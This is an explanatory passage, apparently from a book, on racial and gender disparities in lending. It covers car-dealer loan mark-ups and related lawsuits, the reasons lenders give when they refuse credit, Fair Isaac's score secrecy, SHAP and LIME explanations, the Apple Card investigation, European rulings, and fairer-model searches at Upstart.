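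| Lender | Black customers with a mark-up | White customers with a mark-up | Average for Black customers | Average for white customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC, 1999–2003 | 53.4 percent | 28.2 percent | $656 | $244 |
| Nissan, 1993–2000 | 71.8 percent | 46.7 percent | $970 | $462 |

Black customers paid higher average mark-ups than white customers in all six of GMAC's credit tiers. In the second-best tier they paid $523, more than white customers paid in the fourth-best ($436). Differences in credit risk can't easily explain this, because GMAC had already charged for risk in the buy rate.

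The 5 percent of GMAC customers with the largest mark-ups paid 42 percent of all mark-up charges. At Ford's lending arm, Black customers were 11.6 percent of those whose race Cohen could identify, but 38 percent of those with the 500 largest mark-ups. One of them, whom Ford had placed in its top credit tier, borrowed $31,406. Interest at the buy rate would have cost $7,391, and the dealer's mark-up added $15,390.

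Dealers could also change the customer's tier. Nissan limited mark-ups to 3 points except in its middle tier, where it allowed 5. Cohen found that dealers had moved 4 percent of Black customers and 2.3 percent of white customers down from a better tier they had qualified for, and had charged them mark-ups of more than 3 points. These customers also paid a higher buy rate, as though the model had judged them riskier.

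These figures come close to a natural experiment because the formula and the dealer set separate parts of the same price. There is a large racial gap in the dealer's part. The figures can't establish that the buy rate was fair, and Black customers were also less likely to get the lenders' low promotional rates.

### The lenders' objections

The lenders hired prominent economists, including James Heckman, to dispute Cohen's analysis. One argument was that customers with bad credit took up more of the dealer's time. But among customers GMAC approved instantly, Black customers paid an average mark-up of $393, and white customers paid $108. Dealers also weren't charging for the risk of default, since the lender bore it.

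The lenders also suggested that dealers might offer a cheaper car in exchange for a costlier loan. Cohen found the opposite in Honda's records, where customers who gave the dealer more profit on the car also paid larger mark-ups on their loans.

The hardest objection to settle was that Cohen should have controlled for more facts about each sale. In Nissan's Maryland data, Black customers paid $792 more than white customers. Controlling for the size and length of the loan cut the gap to $645, and adding other factors cut it to $246. Much of the second drop came from controlling for the dealership, so Black customers seem to have bought more often from dealers who charged everyone a lot. The lender's policy still costs Black customers more, even though such a dealer isn't treating customers differently by race. The remaining $246 is harder to excuse. One of Nissan's experts wanted over 120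 control variables and reported no significant gap in some analyses, but those used 30 variables and only 34 customers, so they could hardly have detected one.

Competition made mark-ups hard to give up. In 1992 Nissan replaced them with a fixed payment to dealers, partly because customers with higher mark-ups defaulted more often. Dealers immediately took so much business to other lenders that the programme failed. Cohen later found that 1.1 percent of Nissan's customers fell 90 days behind when the dealer earned $250 or less from the loan, compared with 11.2 percent when the dealer earned $3,000 or more. Bigger loans and weaker finances probably explain some of that difference, but the higher loan payments may also have caused some of the defaults.

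Limiting dealers' discretion reduced the gap in mark-ups between Black and white customers. After Ford capped mark-ups at 3 points in November 2002, the average fell from $749 to $540 for Black customers and rose from $331 to $348 for white customers, so the gap more than halved. Publicity about the lawsuits may have helped, since more customers knew to bargain.

By 2006 eleven lenders had settled and agreed to cap mark-ups. The only case decided on its merits was against Primus, a Ford subsidiary, and the judge ruled for the borrowers. GMAC settled in 2004 and agreed to cap mark-ups for three years at 2.5 points, or 2 points on loans longer than five years. It also promised Black and Hispanic customers 1.25 million loan offers without a mark-up, but it paid the borrowers no compensation, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2023), whose lawyers helped bring the case. Cohen estimated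 that the cap would save minority customers $114 million and white customers, who were far more numerous, $139 million.

### Ally and Countrywide

In December 2013 Ally, formerly GMAC, agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers, to settle claims by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department. The agencies alleged that Ally's policy had led more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers to pay higher mark-ups than white borrowers. The difference for Black borrowers was about 0.29 percentage points. Ally did not admit wrongdoing.

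Unlike Cohen, the agencies had no licence records, so they estimated each borrower's race from surname and address. Lenders and Republicans in Congress objected that this exaggerated the gap. In a study commissioned by the lenders' trade association, the consultancy Charles River Associates argued that the method counted too many borrowers as minorities and that ordinary market differences explained most of the remaining gap.

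Such guesses can make a gap look larger or smaller. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white borrowers live in two neighbourhoods, with 80 of the Black borrowers and 20 of the white borrowers in the first. An agency counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as Black and everyone in the second as white. If dealers charge Black borrowers $600 and white borrowers $300, the true gap is $300 but the agency finds $180. If instead dealers charge everyone in the first neighbourhood $600 and everyone in the second $300, the true gap is $180 but the agency finds $300. The Bureau's method was less crude because it combined surnames with addresses and used probabilities, but it could also err in either direction. The critics were right to doubt the exact figure, though Cohen's results make it unlikely that the method alone produced the gap.

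In 2018 Congress cancelled the Bureau's guidance on lenders' responsibility for mark-ups, though the gap in car lending had probably not disappeared. *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (Butler, Mayer and Weston, 2022) found that minority borrowers paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers but defaulted less often, which, by the outcome test, points to bias.

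Mortgage lenders had a similar system. In the case Countrywide settled in 2011, the Justice Department alleged not only the steering into subprime loans described earlier but also that the company set a base price from each borrower's credit risk and then let its loan officers and outside brokers change it. As a result, the department said, more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher fees and rates than white borrowers with similar credit. No court ruled on the allegations. The department had earlier accused another mortgage lender, Long Beach, of discriminatory pricing through both its branches and its brokers.

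Cases like these will now be harder to bring for car loans, because they challenged the unequal effects of a policy that was the same for everyone, and Regulation B no longer covers such effects. Cubita and Hartmann, two industry lawyers, one of whom had represented GMAC, argued for that reading of the law twenty years earlier in *The ECOA Discrimination Proscription and Disparate Impact* (2006).

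### When people know more than the model

Taking away all discretion would also lose useful information. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. The firms used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a slider for raising or lowering the limit and told them to use it if they had private information about the customer.

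The firms with the slider moved further from the recommendations, but they didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13 percent more at these firms than at the others, and their customers' average credit score on a separate 100-point scale rose 2 to 3 points more.

The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. People added nothing measurable for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Firms with the slider did worse with customers that many suppliers were competing for, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales. They were more likely to write comments about the customers whose limits they changed most, which suggests they had information the model lacked.

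The experiment lasted only a few months, and one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board. It also had no data on race, so it can't show whether the adjustments were fair. Still, its results fit newer research on loan officers who work with software. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses. They found that officers added more profit to the software's recommendations when they used information that is hard to put into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. In another field experiment, by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the software's advice (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

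Car dealers also had information that the model lacked. They could often tell which customers didn't know their credit was good or wouldn't shop around, but this helped them charge more, not predict who would repay. Dealers lost nothing if a high mark-up led to default, whereas a supplier who raises a customer's limit loses money if the customer doesn't pay. Discretion is therefore more likely to add knowledge when the person using it knows something about the borrower's ability to repay and loses money if they are wrong.

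Lenders can also check some kinds of discretion more easily than others. After a low-side override, the lender learns whether the borrower repaid and can use that to evaluate the officer's exceptions. A high-side override leaves no loan to check, which is a good reason to have someone else review those refusals, as Deposit Guaranty's new owner did.

A dealer's mark-up was hard for anyone else to check, because the customer saw only one interest rate, after a credit check. A former dealership finance manager, who testified for the borrowers, said dealers prepared the paperwork so that customers wouldn't realise that the person across the desk "has the ability to control the customer's price of credit". This is close to bias laundering, although the bias never entered the formula, because the credit check made the whole price look calculated, including the part the dealer had chosen. The trade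 magazine F&I and Showroom reported that GMAC and Nissan's lending arm argued on appeal that they weren't responsible for what dealers did. GMAC's settlement required a notice that the rate might be negotiable, but it didn't require the dealer to show the customer the buy rate.

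## Reasons for refusal and who answers for them

Car buyers in the GMAC and Nissan cases couldn't object to the dealer's mark-up because nobody had told them about it. Applicants refused because of a score have much the same problem unless someone has to tell them why. A true and specific reason gives the applicant something to dispute, and an examiner can compare it with the reasons other people received. Laundering bias is easier when the reason stays hidden, or when the lender, the credit bureau and the developer of the formula can each blame another.

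### What lenders must tell refused applicants

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must either give its main reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant missed the passing score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons.

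The duty to give reasons did not cover people who accepted a loan on worse terms. Peggy Twohig, an FTC official, explained this at a congressional hearing in September 2000 (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2856—Fair Credit Full Disclosure Act*, 2000). If a low score led a lender to offer a more expensive loan, applicants had a right to the reasons only if they turned the offer down. Those who accepted might never learn that their score had raised the price.

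At a public forum transcribed in the Federal Trade Commission's *The Consumer and Credit Scoring* (1999), Pete McCorkell, Fair Isaac's general counsel, described how the company found reasons for refusal. It compared the applicant's points for each characteristic with the maximum, then listed in order the four characteristics that had lost the most points. On the invented card from the first section, the maximum is 40 points for the home, 35 for time in the job and 45 for missed payments, and the cut-off is 90. The method gives these results for three refused applicants.

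| Applicant | Score | Lost on home | Lost on job | Lost on missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter, two years in the job, no missed payments | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Renting and time in job, tied |
| Owner, ten years in the job, missed payments | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Missed payments |
| Renter, two years in the job, missed payments | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Missed payments |

All of these reasons are true, but they don't help the applicants equally. The renter with no missed payments could pass by staying in the job for three more years or by buying a home, which would probably require a loan. The renter with missed payments could raise their score by clearing them, but only to 80, and the lender would refuse again for reasons it had listed lower down.

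The commentary also lets lenders name a characteristic without explaining how it counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" is enough, so someone one month short of five years in a job gets the same notice as someone who started a job last week.

### Why a true reason may not help

Caryl Iseman, a forum participant who advised borrowers, had brought a credit report that gave the number of recent inquiries as one of its reasons. Inquiries are checks by lenders a person has applied to, and this borrower had one. McCorkell replied that one inquiry was average but slightly riskier than none, and might have lowered the score by three points. The system always produced four reasons, even for someone with a nearly perfect score.

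Iseman pointed out that three points could matter a great deal to a borrower with a score of 639 at a lender that required 640. The commentary on Regulation B describes a different method that compares the applicant's points with the average applicant's. Under that method, a single inquiry would probably not have appeared on the list. So the choice of method can change the reasons listed even when the formula is a simple table.

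Borrowers wanted to know how to act on the reasons, and Fair Isaac would not tell them. McCorkell said this was partly because the company used several scorecards. Someone whose file changed could move to a different scorecard, where the same facts were worth different points. Scores also change as old debts and inquiries age, even if the borrower does nothing.

Sensible financial decisions can also hurt a borrower's score. Suppose someone owes $1,000 on each of four cards with $5,000 limits, which is 20 percent of their available credit. If they move all the debt to the card with the lowest interest rate and close the other three, they still owe $4,000 but are using 80 percent of their limit. McCorkell agreed that consolidating debts this way could lower a score.

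### Fair Isaac's case for secrecy

At the time, most borrowers couldn't see their scores. Under a 1996 law, people had a right to everything in their credit files except the scores. Lenders could still share a score voluntarily, unless their contracts with Fair Isaac prohibited it. Kirk Willison, who handled government affairs for the mortgage lender Countrywide, told the forum that Countrywide's agreement with Fair Isaac barred the company from telling applicants their scores.

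McCorkell said there would be nothing terrible about people seeing their scores. The trouble was that someone with 680 who needed 685 would then ask what to do that afternoon to raise it. Fair Isaac wanted to score people's ordinary behaviour. People who rearranged their accounts to gain five points would be no more likely to repay, and the score would predict less well. McCorkell compared this to a student who takes a preparation course and gets a better test result without knowing more.

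The argument has some force for tricks such as moving balances around just before applying. It is much weaker for payment history and the amount owed, which McCorkell said mattered most. Years of punctual payments are hard to fake, and someone who pays down debts just to raise a score still becomes less risky to lend to.

Secrecy could harm borrowers, which Fair Isaac's argument left out. Dusty Lashbrook, an executive at the online lender Mortgage.com, said that 40 percent of the customers who classed themselves as subprime borrowers qualified for ordinary loans. Mortgage.com moved them to the cheaper loans, but Lashbrook said many lenders saw such people as a chance for profit. This helps explain why so many people who qualified for ordinary mortgages ended up with subprime ones in the following years.

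The forum also showed how hard it was to find anyone responsible for a score. A representative of the credit bureaus' trade association said lenders had a duty to report accurately and consumers had a duty to check their files. Lenders said they could not reveal the score. Raj Mehra, a consultant to mortgage lenders, said that for many subprime lenders the scoring model they had bought was "literally a black box", so they could not have explained it. Joe Goldberg, from the Pennsylvania attorney general's office, objected that Fair Isaac was making a statement about a person's financial character to a third party and owed that person an explanation.

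### What people learned when the scores came out

Congress took up the matter after a constituent, Chuck Colebrook, asked Representative Chris Cannon of Utah for help in getting a credit score. Cannon's bill would have given everyone access to their own score. In the Senate, Charles Schumer proposed making lenders disclose the score with up to four reasons, and banning contracts like Countrywide's. Neither bill passed, but the pressure led Fair Isaac to disclose more about its scores. Cheryl St. John of Fair Isaac told the House that in June 2000 the company had published every factor in its scores and the weight of each category.

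Payment history made up about 35 percent of a FICO score, debts 30 percent, the length of the credit history 15 percent, and new credit and the mix of credit 10 percent each. Fair Isaac began selling scores to the public in 2001. A 2003 law required mortgage lenders to give applicants their scores, and a 2010 law required lenders to include the score in a refusal notice if they had relied on it.

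The published list contained no race, sex or address, as Fair Isaac had always said. But it gave weights only for broad categories, so outsiders couldn't test whether an input was a proxy for race or sex. People also couldn't be sure that the score they saw was the one a lender would use. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about one in five people who bought a score would get one meaningfully different from the lender's.

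Disclosure was more useful for finding mistakes in the data. A 2013 FTC study found errors serious enough to raise the cost of borrowing in 5 percent of consumers' reports. If a lender refused someone because of such an error, the reason it gave would be false even if it described the formula accurately.

### When a model has thousands of inputs

Anyone who has a points table can calculate how many points an applicant lost on each answer. A machine-learning model has no such table, because the effect of one fact can depend on hundreds of others. Developers therefore use a second method to estimate which inputs mattered. SHAP and LIME are two of the best known.

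SHAP starts from the model's prediction for a typical applicant and adds the real applicant's facts one at a time. It credits each fact with the change it causes in the prediction, averaged over every order in which the facts could be added. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The inputs with the most weight in that formula become the reasons.

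Suppose a model refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 9 percent. An applicant is using 90 percent of their total credit card limit and has recently applied for credit four times.

| Card use | Recent applications | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 4 percent |
| High | None | 10 percent |
| Low | Four | 8 percent |
| High | Four | 16 percent |

High card use adds 6 points of risk if SHAP counts it first and 8 if last, an average of 7. The applications add 4 points if counted first and 6 if last, an average of 5. SHAP therefore ranks card use as the main reason.

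In LIME's copies, card use might range from 80 to 100 percent of the limit, and the number of applications from three to five. If the model treats everyone above half the limit alike, these changes in card use make no difference, while each application adds about 1.5 points. LIME therefore lists the applications as the main reason and may leave out card use.

An applicant who followed LIME's reason and waited for the applications to age would still have a risk of 10 percent, and the lender would refuse again. Cutting card use to below half would lower the risk to 8 percent, enough for approval. But if the lender's limit had been 15 percent, one fewer application would have been enough, and LIME's reason would have identified the easier change. The results also depend on the analyst's settings, since LIME would have detected the effect of card use if its copies had varied more widely.

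Having many related inputs can also keep an important factor off the list of reasons. If 20 inputs all measure card use in slightly different ways, SHAP might give each one 0.35 of the 7 points. None would then make a list of four reasons, although together they mattered most. Developers can group related inputs first, but they have to decide which ones belong together.

Someone can also rig the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately built discriminatory models that SHAP and LIME made look fair. This works because both methods test the model on invented people, and software can learn to recognise them and treat them fairly. This is called fairwashing, and it is close to deliberate bias laundering. Popoola and Sheppard also cite evidence that explanations are less accurate for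 minorities, and conclude that methods applied after a model is built can't certify that its reasoning is fair.

Given these results, an examiner would do better to test the model's decisions directly than to rely on explanations as evidence. The results are less of a problem for applicants dealing with an honest lender, because an approximate reason can still reveal an error in their file.

### The Bureau's circulars

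In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they had to give specific reasons for refusals, however complex their algorithms were. A lender that could not explain a model's refusals could not lawfully use that model to make them. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* noted that lenders were also responsible when another company had supplied the model, which removed one of the excuses heard in 1999.

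In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest box on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if it wasn't the actual reason. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau held that nobody could rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where this would reduce the burden on lenders.

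The withdrawal left the Act and the rule requiring specific reasons unchanged, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advised companies to document how their policies comply with the law itself, because regulators, states and private plaintiffs can still bring cases. Lenders have lost a clear official reading of their duty, and an applicant who sues over a vague notice must now persuade the court without it.

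### The Apple Card complaints

The best-known dispute over an unexplained credit decision concerned the Apple Card, which Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got credit and how much. On 7 November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, though they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property jointly. PYMNTS's *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims* quotes him blaming Apple's "black box algorithm". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a tenfold difference and said it was hard to reach a human who could correct it, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

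Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before asking for a higher limit. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its results in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints, so the bank's later changes couldn't affect the results. They used regression, a statistical method, to compare men and women with equivalent credit characteristics and found similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through unequal effects.

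The department also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained, and the bank could do so every time, citing reasons such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances could have different credit files, for example because only one was named on the mortgage or because one had more credit cards. Many couples believed that sharing finances entitled them both to the same terms. They also had to apply separately, because the card didn't allow a second user on an account.

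This is good evidence against the claim that the bank held women to a higher standard. It is weaker evidence about the total difference between men and women, because the comparison excludes any gap that comes from their credit files. The department published neither that gap nor its regression results, so outsiders cannot check them. It acknowledged that credit files can carry earlier discrimination into today's scores. For example, a woman could have a thinner file because her husband put the mortgage in his name alone, and the test would treat her lower limit as explained by her file.

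The department did criticise how the bank treated its customers. A customer-service agent had been unable to tell Hansson why the limits differed. The bank had hurried to meet the launch date and seemed unprepared for customers surprised by the model's decisions. The law didn't require the bank to explain the difference, since lenders have to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. Rules in effect since 2011 require lenders to notify people who get worse terms because of their credit reports, but for credit cards they cover the interest rate, not the limit.

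So the bank had reasons it could give a regulator but didn't give them to customers. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs started a programme for refused applicants, with steps such as paying on time and reducing card debt that would lead to approval. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The programme's advice was close to what Fair Isaac had refused to give in 1999, though it required months of changed behaviour rather than a quick fix.

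### The European rulings

European law places part of the duty on the company that produces the score. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It can allow them, for example when a contract depends on them, but the person can then ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

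In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score was itself such a decision. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but said the inputs and their weights were a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

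The Court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have to. American applicants faced much the same gap in 1999. The ruling leaves national courts to settle disputes about how heavily a lender relied on a score.

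The Court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the assessment had used their data to reach its result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer sees.

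For the renter with 80 points, such an explanation could be that five years in the job would have brought the score to 100. An American notice can give just "length of employment" as the reason. The European right is more useful to the individual, but it is a poor way to find bias, because each person learns only about their own case. SHAP and LIME don't directly show what change would reverse a refusal, but other methods search for the smallest such change. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems.

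### Whether loan officers gave better reasons

A loan officer's stated reasons for refusal were probably less reliable than a scorecard's. Officers chose the reason after making the decision, so an officer who disliked an applicant could truthfully write that the applicant's debts were high, while approving someone else with the same debts. Checking an officer's reason also means comparing hundreds of similar files, rather than doing the few subtractions needed to check a scorecard's.

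Managers also gave officers vague instructions. McCorkell told the Federal Trade Commission forum that when a manager asks for stricter lending, every officer has a different idea of what that means. Fair Isaac sometimes built statistical models of a lender's past decisions to find out which facts the officers had been using. Lenders with these models didn't have to rely on the officers' own accounts, but applicants had no such model.

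Overrides had the same weakness after lenders adopted scores. Mehra told the forum about a lender whose rate of high-side overrides, or refusals of people with passing scores, had been 30 percent over the previous year, which astonished the executive in charge. Some of these refusals may have followed other written rules, such as a limit on debt relative to income, but Mehra said lenders never documented the reasons. Without those records, nobody would know if an officer had refused someone because of their neighbourhood.

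A complicated model falls somewhere between the two. Its stated reasons may be only approximate, but an examiner can still test it by changing one fact at a time, as with a points table. Officers had the advantage that they could tell an applicant what paperwork was missing, or suggest paying off a card and coming back. But the research on monthly quotas suggests that whether Black borrowers got this help depended partly on how badly the officer needed another loan to meet the quota.

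## Enforcement against models and the search for fairer ones

An examiner can rerun a formula on last year's applicants after dropping one input or moving the cut-off, and count the applicants who would then get a loan. Regulators have rarely published such a test. Most of their cases, including those over overrides and dealers' mark-ups, did not challenge the formula.

### Three cases that reached the model

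From February to October 2010, American Express Centurion Bank used only part of a new scoring system that judged younger and older applicants differently, which Regulation B allows within limits. According to the FDIC and CFPB's *Joint Consent Order* (2012), the partial version improperly gave applicants aged 35 or under a "second look" that older applicants did not get. As with the Spanish-language file at Associates, the bank changed how it treated one group before the other.

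The fault turned up after the FDIC, which insures and supervises banks, and Utah's regulator carried out a routine examination in February 2011. The bank had to rerun the formula to find everyone over 35 whom it had refused under the partial system but would have approved under the finished one. It also had to invite them to reapply and remove its credit checks from their files. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. American Express agreed to refund about $85 million and pay $27.5 million in penalties, but according to the CFPB's *Ending Illegal Credit Card Practices* (2012), those sums also covered other violations, such as illegal late fees and misleading debt collection.

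CompuCredit, a company that marketed credit cards to people with low scores, used a model that tracked how customers spent. It advertised one card with a limit of up to $3,250. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the company held back half the limit until the fourth month and cut it further for customers who used the card at places such as marriage counsellors, tyre-repair shops, bars, pool halls, pawnshops and massage parlours. Cash advances also counted against customers, although the company had promoted them as a benefit of the card. It sometimes cut a limit below what the customer already owed, then charged a fee for exceeding it.

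The FTC relied on CompuCredit's mailings and phone scripts, and argued that the company had deceived customers by not telling them about the model. It did not allege that the model was inaccurate or discriminatory. Penalising marriage counselling may have hurt married people, and marital status is a protected characteristic, but the FTC didn't need to show this to win a deception case. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) estimated that customers would get more than $114 million in credits from reversed fees. The company also had to prominently disclose restrictions on a new card's available credit, but the announced terms did not stop it from scoring people by where they shopped.

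The third case concerned Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. Until September 2017 its refinancing scorecard included the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or to get worse terms.

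The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document, does not give the size of the gap. Its evidence is mostly about how Earnest worked. Staff had chosen the model's inputs and weights by guessing what would predict default, and nobody had tested the results for unequal effects. Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model, for instance by giving a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. In internal messages, they discussed one another's biases. Earnest allegedly designed a later model at least partly to reproduce the underwriters' decisions. Bias laundering could happen this way, although the attorney general called the earlier decisions arbitrary and did not accuse the underwriters of racial prejudice.

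Earnest denied the allegations but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. It also promised not to use the default rate, which it had dropped nearly eight years earlier, or any ranking of colleges. It must test its models every year, keep a record of their data, settings and test results, and hand over data when the attorney general asks. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) described the models as artificial intelligence, but the scorecard that included the default rate was a points system that people had built by hand.

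All three companies settled, so no court ruled on their models. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) report in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that by 2022 nobody had successfully challenged credit scores for their unequal effects. They attribute this partly to official guidance that defined business need broadly, and partly to lenders' credible argument that scores had widened access to credit for minorities. There may be more enforcement that the public doesn't see. Asurity's *Credit Algorithms, Disparate Impact, and The Search For Less Discriminatory Alternatives* (2023) notes that in 2021 the FDIC referred a bank to the Justice Department over the same college default rate, which is typically higher at historically Black colleges.

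### How to search for a fairer model

Instead of removing one suspicious input, a search for a less discriminatory alternative treats the whole model as replaceable.

The developer first divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 42 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other, the ratio is 0.70. Employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of a serious gap, and some lenders use a cutoff of 0.90. The developer doesn't adjust for credit history at this stage, because a fairer model may exist even when the current one uses legitimate inputs.

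Software then trains many models, varying the training settings and which inputs are left out. The developer tests each model on loans not used in training and plots its accuracy against its approval ratio. The developer can discard most of the models because another is better on both measures. Among the rest, a better ratio always comes with lower accuracy. The developer decides how much accuracy the lender can give up and picks the model with the best ratio within that limit.

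The three hypothetical models below score the same 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. The lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. AUC is the accuracy measure used earlier.

| Invented model | AUC | First group approved | Second group approved | Approval ratio | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.740 | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | 51 | $229,500 |
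| Alternative A | 0.737 | 590 | 475 | 0.81 | 56 | $224,500 |
| Alternative B | 0.715 | 570 | 525 | 0.92 | 66 | $184,500 |

Alternative A approves 55 more people from the second group and costs the lender about 2 percent of its profit, while Alternative B approves 105 more and costs almost 20 percent. A lender that refuses to lose any accuracy will keep the existing model. The table doesn't determine which of these choices is right.

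Developers can also get similar results by rebalancing the training data or building a fairness goal into the training. A lender that bought its model from another company usually can't retrain it, but it can still change the cut-off, as the lender with the invented card did when it lowered it from 90 to 80.

### The challenge to Upstart

The best public record of a search for fairer models concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans funded by banks and investors. Its model uses data on borrowers' education, which Upstart argued would help people with short credit histories. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, in effect a promise not to take enforcement action over the model. According to Kumar and colleagues, critics objected that the Bureau had not tried to reproduce Upstart's own analysis of the model's fairness.

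In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study, *Educational Redlining*, which concluded that using education data led to higher charges for borrowers from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges than for similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, and five Democratic senators wrote to the company. In December the Center, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, with access to Upstart's model and its data.

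Before the tests began, Upstart changed its use of education data, grouping colleges by graduates' average income instead of students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10 percent more than the average for colleges of that kind, the model treated the college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges. The adjustment stopped these colleges from scoring lower as a group, but it relied on their racial make-up.

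The monitor looked for close proxies rather than judging who was right about the 2020 study. A close proxy is an input that predicts repayment only or mainly because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. The monitor found no good evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could reveal that a borrower was 62 or over, but they seemed to predict repayment for other reasons. The method could not detect proxies that the software built by combining inputs.

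The approval gap was easier to find. Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates, as did Hispanic applicants in the later data, but their ratios were above 0.90. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold. Upstart told reporters that the approval gap was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well be true, but Upstart might still have been able to use a model with a smaller gap.

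### What the search found

The monitor's search produced many models, most of which were much less accurate or no fairer. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) gives details of two. Its error figures are in points on Upstart's confidential scale.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
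| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants accepted | 3.7 percent more | 10.5 percent more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6 percent less | 12.2 percent less |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its income at first. Its partners would have borne the lower returns, and Upstart feared that they would take their money elsewhere. The estimated losses are probably too high. They are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicted every borrower's risk correctly, but the monitor found that it overestimated defaults. They also leave out the profit from applicants whom that model rejected but who would have repaid.

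Upstart's error measure combines two predictions, whether borrowers will default and whether they will repay early, which costs investors interest. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment, which is no hardship for the borrower. Model 4 missed more of the people who would default, but it was also less likely to wrongly flag people who would repay.

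The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead asked Upstart to run the same kind of search each time it updated the model. Lenders will continue to replace models before reviews are finished, because they can retrain them faster than outsiders can examine them.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's advice. It tests for gaps before every update and searches for alternatives when the ratio falls below 0.90. But according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), it rejected the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

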